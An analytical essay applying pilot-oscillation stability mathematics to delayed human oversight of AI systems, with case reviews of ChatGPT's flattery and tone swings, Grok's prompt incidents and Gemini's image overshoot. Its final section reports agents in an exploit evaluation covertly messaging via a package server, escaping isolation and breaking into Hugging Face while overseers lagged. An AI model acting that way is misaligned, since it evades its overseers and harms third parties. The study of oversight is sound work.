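When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the limiter has full control. The constant β sets how close to the boundary the handover happens.

In one test, the pilot tried to force the aircraft through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The limiter prevented this while always leaving the pilot some authority. But near the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down for part of a 50-second period. As it approached the floor, λ rose and the backup manoeuvre pushed it back up. The margin then grew, λ fell, and the pilot's command took it down again.

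The pilot was deliberately challenging the limit, not trying to correct an error, so this was not a pilot-induced oscillation in the usual sense. The feedback ran through the limiter, which kept changing the pilot's share of control. The result still shows that an automatic safeguard can create a new feedback loop with a human, and that this loop can oscillate even when the safeguard works as intended.

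Singletary and colleagues say they could reduce the bouncing by letting the limiter take over more fully near the boundary or by using a stronger backup manoeuvre. In their formula, a smaller β would make the limiter take over more fully and would also spread the handover over a wider range of altitude. They made neither change because they wanted the pilot to keep adequate authority near the boundary. The limiter was already intervening relatively far from the floor, so an earlier handover would have restricted the pilot even more. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, instead propose limiting the automation's share of control and keeping disengagement always possible, but they have tested this only in simulation.

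An automatic system that keeps opposing the pilot can be more dangerous than one that yields to the pilot's input and then resumes control. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300-600 accidentally selected a go-around and then engaged the autopilot. The autopilot trimmed the nose up to climb while the pilot pushed it down to land, and the opposing commands hid how far out of trim the aircraft had become. When the pilot disconnected the autopilot and tried to climb away, the nose rose to 52.6 degrees. The aircraft slowed to 78 knots, stalled at 1,800 feet and crashed.

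## Judging whether an overseer would destabilise a fast automated process

An overseer is a person who watches an automated process and corrects it after seeing its results. Overseers face a version of the pilot's problem, because the process keeps running while they collect evidence and decide what to do. The stability calculation for pilots can help show whether an overseer's corrections would shrink an error or set off a growing oscillation. The answer depends heavily on what the error would do if nobody corrected it.

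### Describing the loop

In this invented example, an insurance company uses an AI system to approve claims. After an update, the system approves 100 too many claims a day. An overseer audits its decisions and adjusts the approval threshold. The overseer must first identify five things, each with a counterpart in the cockpit.

| | Pilot | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Error observed | Nose too high or too low | Too many or too few approvals |
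| Correction applied | Stick movement | Change in the approval threshold |
| Full delay, τ | From the nose moving to the stick taking effect | Two days for the audit and one to install the new threshold |
| Strength of correction, K | Pilot gain combined with aircraft gain | Share of the observed error removed per day |
| Limit on speed | Top speed of the control surface | Number of cases the auditors can review per day |

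The delay runs from the start of the fault to the moment the correction takes effect. Here it is still three days even if the overseer decides within an hour, just as most of the lag in the YF-22 would have remained even if the pilot had reacted faster.

One system can have several loops with different delays, so each loop needs its own calculation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting a single AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which designers watch results across many cases and eventually retrain the system. Longer-term oversight often relies on data collected over days or weeks.

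The strength of a correction, K, is its actual effect, which may differ from the intended one. If the overseer means to remove 30 percent of the error per day but each threshold change has twice the expected effect, K is 0.6 instead of 0.3.

The limit on speed can lengthen the delay. If the auditors can review 200 cases a day and the system sends them 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day, and after four days a new case has to wait two days. A control surface at its top speed falls behind in a similar way. Unlike a control surface, the auditors can keep up by checking less carefully, which keeps the delay short but weakens their corrections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human-in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases.

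The simplest equation for the loop is:

rate of change of the error = a × (error now) − K × (error τ days ago)

The number a is zero if uncorrected errors stay the same size, negative if they fade and positive if they grow. The mathematician Hayes proved the exact conditions under which the error dies away, and *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) states them.

### If errors persist

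Suppose the system will go on approving 100 claims a day too many until someone changes the threshold. The loop is then the same as in the crossover model, with K in place of the crossover frequency, so it is stable if

Kτ < π/2

With a three-day delay, K must be below 0.52 per day. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) derives a limit with the same factor of π/2 for authorities who use delayed data to control the spread of a disease.

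A loop below this limit can still overshoot several times before it settles. To avoid overshoot, the error has to shrink smoothly, in proportion to e^(−rt) for some rate r. Putting this into the equation gives K = r × e^(−rτ), which is never larger than 1/(eτ), where e is 2.718. The condition for no overshoot is therefore

Kτ ≤ 1/e

With a three-day delay, this limits K to 0.12 per day. The table shows the error, in approvals per day above (+) or below (−) the right number, for three strengths of correction.

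| Day | K = 0.1 | K = 0.3 | K = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| 3 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| 6 | +70 | +10 | −80 |
| 9 | +45 | −40 | −98 |
| 12 | +28 | −20 | +111 |
| 15 | +17 | +10 | +104 |
| 18 | +10 | +13 | −148 |
| 21 | +6 | +1 | −107 |
| 24 | +4 | −6 | +194 |

If the overseer removes 10 percent of the observed error per day, the error shrinks slowly and never changes sign. At 30 percent, the error has almost gone by day 6, but the system then approves too few claims for about a week. At 60 percent, the swings grow, even though each change to the threshold looks right given the latest audit. These figures assume that the overseer adjusts the threshold continuously. If the overseer instead makes one change a day, using figures that are three days old, the stability limit falls from 52 percent per day to about 45 percent.

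### If errors fade by themselves

A storm might bring in unusual claims that the system handles badly, and the error would fade as those claims stopped arriving. If an error fades at a rate higher than K, no delay can destabilise the loop. The loop's gain is highest for very slow swings, where it equals K divided by the rate of fading, so the gain is always below one. Each late correction then creates a smaller error than the one it was meant to remove, as in the example of the gust with a gain of 0.8.

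If K is higher than the rate of fading, the delay still has a limit, but the limit is higher than it would be without fading. With K at 0.6 per day, fading at 0.2 per day raises the longest stable delay from 2.6 days to 3.4 days, so the growing swings in the last column of the table would die away.

A correction can be pointless even if it does not destabilise the process. An error that fades at a rate of 0.2 per day shrinks by 95 percent in 15 days. An overseer with a 15-day delay would correct an error that had almost disappeared, and would mostly add a new one in the opposite direction. The overseer can estimate the rate of fading from past errors that nobody corrected.

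### If errors grow

An error can grow if the system learns from its own decisions, or if dishonest customers tell each other that false claims succeed. The correction strength K must then exceed the error's growth rate a, or the error will outgrow the corrections. K also has an upper limit, because strong corrections that arrive late make the error swing. With a delay of τ, the two limits meet when aτ = 1, and no proportional correction works above that value.

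An error that grows at a rate of a per day doubles every 0.69/a days, so the overseer's corrections have to take effect within 1.44 doubling times. The usable range of correction strengths becomes very narrow well before the delay reaches that limit.

| aτ | Delay in doubling times | Usable range of Kτ | Highest K ÷ lowest K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 to 1.42 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.50 to 1.27 | 2.5 |
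| 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.75 to 1.13 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.90 to 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.44 | None | – |

An overseer who acts after a three-day delay can correct an error that doubles every week, but not one that doubles every two days. At aτ = 0.9 the overseer would have to know the effect of each correction to within a few percent, which is unrealistic for most processes. An overseer would have to act within about 0.63 of the error's doubling time to have the threefold range of gain that the National Research Council's committee wanted for pilots.

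Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, set a much stricter limit on the delay, 0.225 doubling times, for governments that adjust restrictions in response to daily test reports, so that the loop would stay stable even if the restrictions worked better or worse than expected. In the early outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK, before the full lockdowns, cases doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days and reports ran 9 to 12 days behind infections. The delays were between 1.7 and 2.8 doubling times, too long even for the limit of 1.44. Casella concluded that fine adjustment would be feasible only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others.

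The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to an overseer who responds only to the latest known error. A better controller can also use past errors. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof that the best linear controller can tolerate a delay of up to 2/a, or 2.9 doubling times. Casella's benchmark is also a linear controller, and Casella acknowledges that no theorem extends the benchmark's limits to every possible policy.

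A limit on how fast the overseer can correct errors is especially dangerous when the errors grow on their own. Suppose the error doubles every week and the company's rules let the overseer reduce it by at most 50 approvals a day. Once the error exceeds about 500, it grows faster than the overseer can reduce it. Because of the three-day delay, the overseer has to be correcting at full speed by the time the audit shows about 375. Similarly, the unstable aircraft in the 1997 flight experiment was controllable until its elevator could no longer move fast enough.

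### Research that treats oversight as a control loop

Few researchers have made this kind of calculation for AI oversight. The closest example is a simulation in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026), in which an institution uses out-of-date information to punish "radical" behaviour by software agents. Radical behaviour benefits the agents unless the institution punishes it. When the punishment just balances the benefit, the equation for small disturbances is the same as the one for persistent errors, including the π/2 limit.

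Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network. Fixed-policy agents ignored the institution's alarm signal. Reactive agents became radical whenever the alarm was low, and learning agents built up a memory of past punishments. The table shows how often each population went into large swings, which Itkin calls "runaway" although they stay bounded. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed-policy agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
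|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The institution followed the same rule in every column, so the differences come from how the agents responded to it. Punishment does not change what fixed-policy agents do, so with them there is no closed loop. An overseer therefore needs to know whether oversight changes how the process behaves. In a separate test with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway rose from 16 percent when the institution responded most gradually to 64 percent when it responded most sharply.

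The exact percentages mean little, because the figure for reactive agents at the longest delay could range from 64 to 100 percent depending on how runaway is defined. The order of the three populations stayed the same under every definition Itkin tried, and on a denser network. But the agents were very simple and could not communicate or plan, and no human overseer took part.

Delay does little harm in some oversight schemes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses an algorithm that adjusts how cautious an AI system is according to its losses so far. If feedback arrives up to D rounds late, the delay adds an error that shrinks towards zero, on the order of D/(t + 1) after t rounds. The guarantee covers the average loss, which can settle on its target while individual losses are still swinging around it, so the result is consistent with the stability limit.

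Other work uses ideas from control theory without the stability calculation. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt a safety engineering method that treats an organisation as a controller acting on a process through sensors and actuators. They include delays among the possible causes of lost control. The method helps people find hazards, but not work out how much delay is too much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats four conditions for an effective overseer, though someone could meet all four and still correct too late: the power to affect the system, adequate knowledge of it, self-control and suitable intentions.

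Zahn, Patterson and colleagues have applied flight-test methods to "automation-induced oscillations". They attribute these to interactions between the pilot, the software engineer and the vehicle, including its delay, and cite advances in AI as one reason to study them. But they study aircraft. Applying what is known about pilots to people who oversee AI systems is an analogy based on shared mathematics and a few simulations, not on measurements of overseers at work.

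### What overseers share with pilots

The strongest similarity is that evidence arrives late. An overseer who relies on audits, complaints or weekly statistics sees the process as it was some time ago. Corrections made since then may not show up yet, so the overseer can easily correct the same error twice. The equation for the loop describes this mistake whether the delay is half a second or a month.

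Overseers can also come under pressure to correct hard. The Enterprise and the F-14 became unstable when their pilots suddenly needed more accuracy, and a public failure could put a company under similar pressure. Casella describes governments that wait until case numbers are frightening enough to overcome their reluctance and then impose drastic measures, so their response has both a longer delay and a higher gain.

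A system's response to a correction can change without the overseer knowing. Raising the YF-22's landing gear made its stick up to four times as sensitive. Replacing an AI model could likewise change how much a given instruction or threshold affects decisions, even if the overseer's controls look the same. An overseer who learned on the old model would then have to adapt like a pilot new to an aircraft, but much more slowly, because they would see only one result every three days.

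### Where the comparison fails

Pilots have to keep flying while they work out what is wrong, but overseers can often pause the software or go back to an earlier version. They can also run a copy of the software on old cases to measure the effect of a correction before applying it, which an aircraft's designers can only approximate in a simulator. In the claims example, this test would show whether a new threshold removes 30 approvals or 60.

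However, a test on old claims cannot show how customers will respond to the new threshold. Restoring the earlier version does not recover money the company has already paid out, and that version may no longer suit incoming claims.

Overseers can also make one correction and wait for its full effect before making another. This works with any delay if errors persist and each correction has less than twice its intended effect. An overseer of the claims system who removed the whole error in one step would have finished on day 3, while the overseer who removed 30 percent a day would still be overshooting three weeks later.

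Waiting between corrections also helps with growing errors. At aτ = 0.9, the error grows to about 2.5 times its observed size before a correction takes effect. An overseer who waits can reduce the error with a correction of anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 times its observed size. The highest usable correction is therefore 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 1.2 times for continuous correction. However, a new fault may go uncorrected for almost twice the delay.

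Pilots sometimes wait as well. In *Technique*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a pilot recalls struggling for several minutes to hold a light aircraft steady on an instrument approach in 2004. A colleague suggested freezing the controls, noting how the aircraft reacted and then making smaller inputs, which worked. The pilots of the YF-22 and the F-14 had no time to do this, but an overseer with a three-day delay usually has time. An overseer whose corrections cause oscillation has therefore often chosen a poor way of correcting, and a rule about waiting could prevent this.

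The most serious objection is that many failures of automated systems do not involve oscillation. An AI agent might delete a database or publish private information, and the harm is done before anyone can respond. Other errors grow in one direction because nobody corrects them. Delay still determines how much damage occurs in these cases, but the overseer is not destabilising anything, and weaker corrections would make the outcome worse. Aviation has similar cases, such as the end of the second JAS 39 crash.

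An overseer can cause an oscillation only if a correction can go too far and doing so is itself an error. For example, a threshold can be too strict or too lenient, and a safety filter can block too much or too little. Fixing a calculation mistake cannot go too far in this way, so a late fix does not cause a swing. Oscillation also requires the overseer to keep correcting based on results that do not yet reflect earlier corrections. If any of these conditions is missing, the stability limit is irrelevant.

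### Stopping the process instead of correcting it

Pilots can often end an oscillation by releasing the stick, which stops their corrections while the aircraft keeps flying. A stop button for an AI system works differently because it shuts down the automated process and leaves the people in charge.

An overseer of the claims system could leave the threshold alone or switch the system off. Leaving the threshold alone would end the oscillation once the last corrections had taken effect. A fading error would then disappear and a persistent one would stay at the size it had reached, but a growing error would keep growing. Switching the system off would stop new mistakes in all three cases but would delay payments.

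Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

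The requirement for a safe state matters because an aircraft in flight cannot simply halt. A claims system can halt because claims can wait, but a system that balances a power grid may have no safe state unless people or other software can take over immediately. Article 14 does not set a time limit within which an overseer must be able to act, so a company could provide a stop button but learn of a fault too late for the button to help. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that oversight and control are different, and that legal requirements for "human oversight" risk turning vague ideas about them into rules.

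Delay can make repeated correction unstable but not a single stop, although the error keeps growing until the stop takes effect. If an error doubles every two days and the full delay is three days, it grows to 2.8 times its observed size. A company that can tolerate an error of 1,000 therefore has to order the stop when the reported error reaches about 350. Repeated proportional correction could not control this error, because the delay is 1.5 doubling times.

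Casella found the same contrast in the epidemic, where one early and sufficiently strong set of restrictions could suppress an outbreak that governments could not control by fine adjustment. The number of people reported as ill kept rising long after the restrictions began, to 8 times its starting level in Italy and 10 times in France. A government that waited until its hospitals were nearly full would therefore have acted far too late.

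An overseer who keeps stopping and restarting a process is still correcting it, in the strongest way possible. The error rate falls while the system is off, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault, so a low rate is a poor reason to restart. The overseer needs evidence that the fault is gone, for example from running the repaired system on old claims.

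## Checking the record of corrections to AI systems

AI companies have published dated accounts of some of their corrections, so it is possible to check whether delayed correction has caused an oscillation in practice. A record shows one only if it meets three conditions:

1. The same quantity goes too far one way, then too far the other way, then back again.
2. Each new error results from the correction of the last one, not from an unrelated fault.
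3. The overseer makes each correction before knowing the full effect of the one before.

A single overshoot fails this test, and so does a quick rollback that ends the problem. Reversals alone prove little, because a company that adjusted its system in random directions would reverse its previous change about half the time.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28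 April it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the return to the earlier version was complete after about five.

OpenAI initially said that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update. It did not publish a figure for how much more flattering the model became.

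The GPT‑4o episode was one error and one timely rollback, so it was not an oscillation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the aim was to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. As far as the company's accounts show, the update was not correcting an earlier error in the opposite direction.

If users' approval rises when the model flatters them, an overseer who adjusts the model to win approval will push it the wrong way however quickly the ratings arrive, so delay was not the main fault here either. The loop drifts in one direction instead of oscillating.

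### Whether ChatGPT's tone kept swinging

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In its launch announcement, the company said that the share of flattering replies in targeted tests had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. Many users found the new model cold. On 15 August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because of feedback that it felt "too formal", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The company called the changes subtle.

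GPT-5 is the best candidate for an overshoot caused by the April correction. OpenAI had worked to reduce flattery, and GPT-5, its next major model, seemed too cold. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI did not say that the work on flattery had made it formal.

The table combines these events with later adjustments reported in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) and Gangwar's *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (2026). The direction listed for each adjustment is a judgement based on the wording of the announcement.

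| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Warmer (flattering) |
| 28 April 2025 | Rollback | Cooler |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Cooler |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 made "warmer and friendlier" | Warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1, more conversational | Warmer |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant made more conversational | Warmer |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant made "more measured and grounded" | Cooler |
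| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats and less emotional language | Unclear |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant made to use fewer teasing phrases | Unclear |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant made more natural in conversation | Warmer |
| About 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant made "more fun to talk to" | Warmer |

Without the two unclear entries, the record has eight pairs of consecutive changes, and the direction reverses in four of them. Coin tosses would produce the same number of reversals on average. This is no evidence of an oscillation, but it does not rule one out, because an overseer can make several corrections in the same direction during one swing.

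The timing of the corrections is more informative. OpenAI took eight days to respond to complaints about GPT-5. A steady oscillation has a period of four times the delay, so an eight-day delay would make the corrections reverse every 16 days, or half a period. The corrections from April 2025 onwards changed direction after 109, 179 and 107 days, which would require a delay of roughly two to three months. That is far too long for a change to a system prompt, but it could fit a correction that has to wait for a new model.

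The changes of early 2026 came faster, 19 and 21 days apart, and are the closest match to a short-delay oscillation. The January update made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and the February one made it more measured, but OpenAI did not say in its release notes that the first led to the second. The March change responded to several complaints, so it was not simply a return to warmth. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could safely answer, lectured them and made unwarranted assumptions about their feelings. The new model dropped phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

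The cause of those complaints may date from October 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress and calm the conversation. A model trained to look for distress could easily overshoot and start reassuring people who were not upset. OpenAI does not make this connection, and the complaints concerned a later model.

User feedback is also an unreliable measure of the error. Axios noted that people had become attached to ChatGPT's personality and rebelled when it changed. If users object to change itself, every correction will produce complaints, even one of exactly the right size. Users also want different things. The August change towards warmth drew a backlash too, and a headline in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* contrasts users who thought the flattery was as bad as ever with a reporter who found otherwise in their own tests.

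ChatGPT's tone has changed direction several times, but nothing published shows that each correction caused the next error. To show whether they did, OpenAI would have to run the same tests for flattery and coldness on every version and give its reason for each change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that in October 2026 the company dropped most of the style rules from its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. That may make versions harder to compare.

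OpenAI has also made one change that could weaken such a loop. GPT-5.1 came with more preset personalities, including "Friendly", "Efficient" and "Candid". Users who can choose a tone have less reason to demand that the company change it for everyone.

### A clearer reversal that was not an oscillation

The release notes record a simpler case, involving how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on a question before answering. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened this time for the Standard and Light settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also shortened the Extended time by mistake. On 3 February it shortened the Standard time a little more, and on 4 February it restored the Extended time.

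OpenAI only lowered the Standard thinking time, but it lowered Extended by accident and restored it 25 days later. The delay was long for so simple a mistake, but the correction could not overshoot because it restored a known value. An overseer reading such a log has to follow each setting separately, because on a quick reading OpenAI seems to have cut the thinking time twice and then reversed itself.

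The notes also record that in June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model that was less than a week old, after automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. It had two widely reported failures in 2025. In May it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI publicly blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review of changes to them and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

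In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In an apology on 12 July, xAI said a software update late on 7 July had accidentally reactivated old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The instructions were active for about 16 hours. The company noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and later removed the instructions.

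By xAI's account, the two failures had separate causes and the May correction did not produce the July error, so they do not form an oscillation. The July error could also be read as a single overshoot. In June Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. In early July xAI published a prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it deleted that line on 8 July. If that line contributed to the error, xAI overcorrected a perceived bias and then withdrew the correction. The company instead blames the old instructions, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects. On either reading, the record lacks the repeated swings that the test requires.

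### Gemini's image generator in 2024

An earlier case shows an overshoot more plainly. In February 2024 Google added a feature for creating pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon found that it depicted groups such as Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. Google paused the feature on 22 February, about three weeks after launch.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests for which a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that these faults had led the model to "overcompensate in some cases".

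Google was trying to avoid a known weakness of image generators, which often showed only one type of person, and it overshot. It then paused the feature instead of correcting it in the opposite direction, and began to restore it about six months later with a new image model. The three weeks from launch to pause are an upper limit on how long Google took to respond after learning of the problem.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

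In the next case the overseers were much slower than the process. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, acting on computers without step-by-step human direction. They were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they could install software through a shared package server. Agents used the server as a message board and a route to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

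OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it give most of the dates. The date the attack on Hugging Face ended comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| What the agents did | Onset | First sign noticed | Intervention | Time from onset to intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
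| Left messages for each other on the package server | 12 May | Late May | 5 July: OpenAI takes the server offline | 54 days |
| Gained administrator access to the server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July: same action | 9 days |
| Built a new message board and regained internet access | 8 July | 19 July | 19–20 July: OpenAI stops the evaluations and begins containment | 11–12 days |
| Ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Not stated to the day | 13 July: Hugging Face cuts network access | About 2 days |

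OpenAI's second intervention came about six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face's defenders may not have been entirely responsible for ending it. The independent evaluator METR investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. METR did not investigate OpenAI's response, so the company's own account is the main evidence for how long that response took.

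The agents' activity grew much faster than OpenAI responded. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Growth from 50 to 1,200 is 4.6 doublings, or roughly one a day. Continuous correction works only if the delay is below the limit given earlier, 1.44 doubling times, and OpenAI's delay was about ten. The comparison is rough because OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, but it shows that the company could not have controlled the activity by adjusting its safeguards at that pace.

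OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. A day later the agents had found another way to leave messages, by writing them into folder names. The error returned in the same direction after the correction, so the sequence looks only a little like an oscillation. The July correction was too narrow, and a stronger one would have helped.

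The correction therefore failed because it was late and incomplete. Slow detection explains only part of the delay. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, one day after the agents gained administrator access. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. Another team had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. More sensitive alarms would not have removed the delay between seeing the signs and understanding them.

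The alert of 19 July also depended partly on luck. It came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the technical report treats that activity as separate from the events that led to the break-in. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

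Hugging Face responded faster, but the worst of the intrusion took place over a weekend. The agents went from running code on one of the company's machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.
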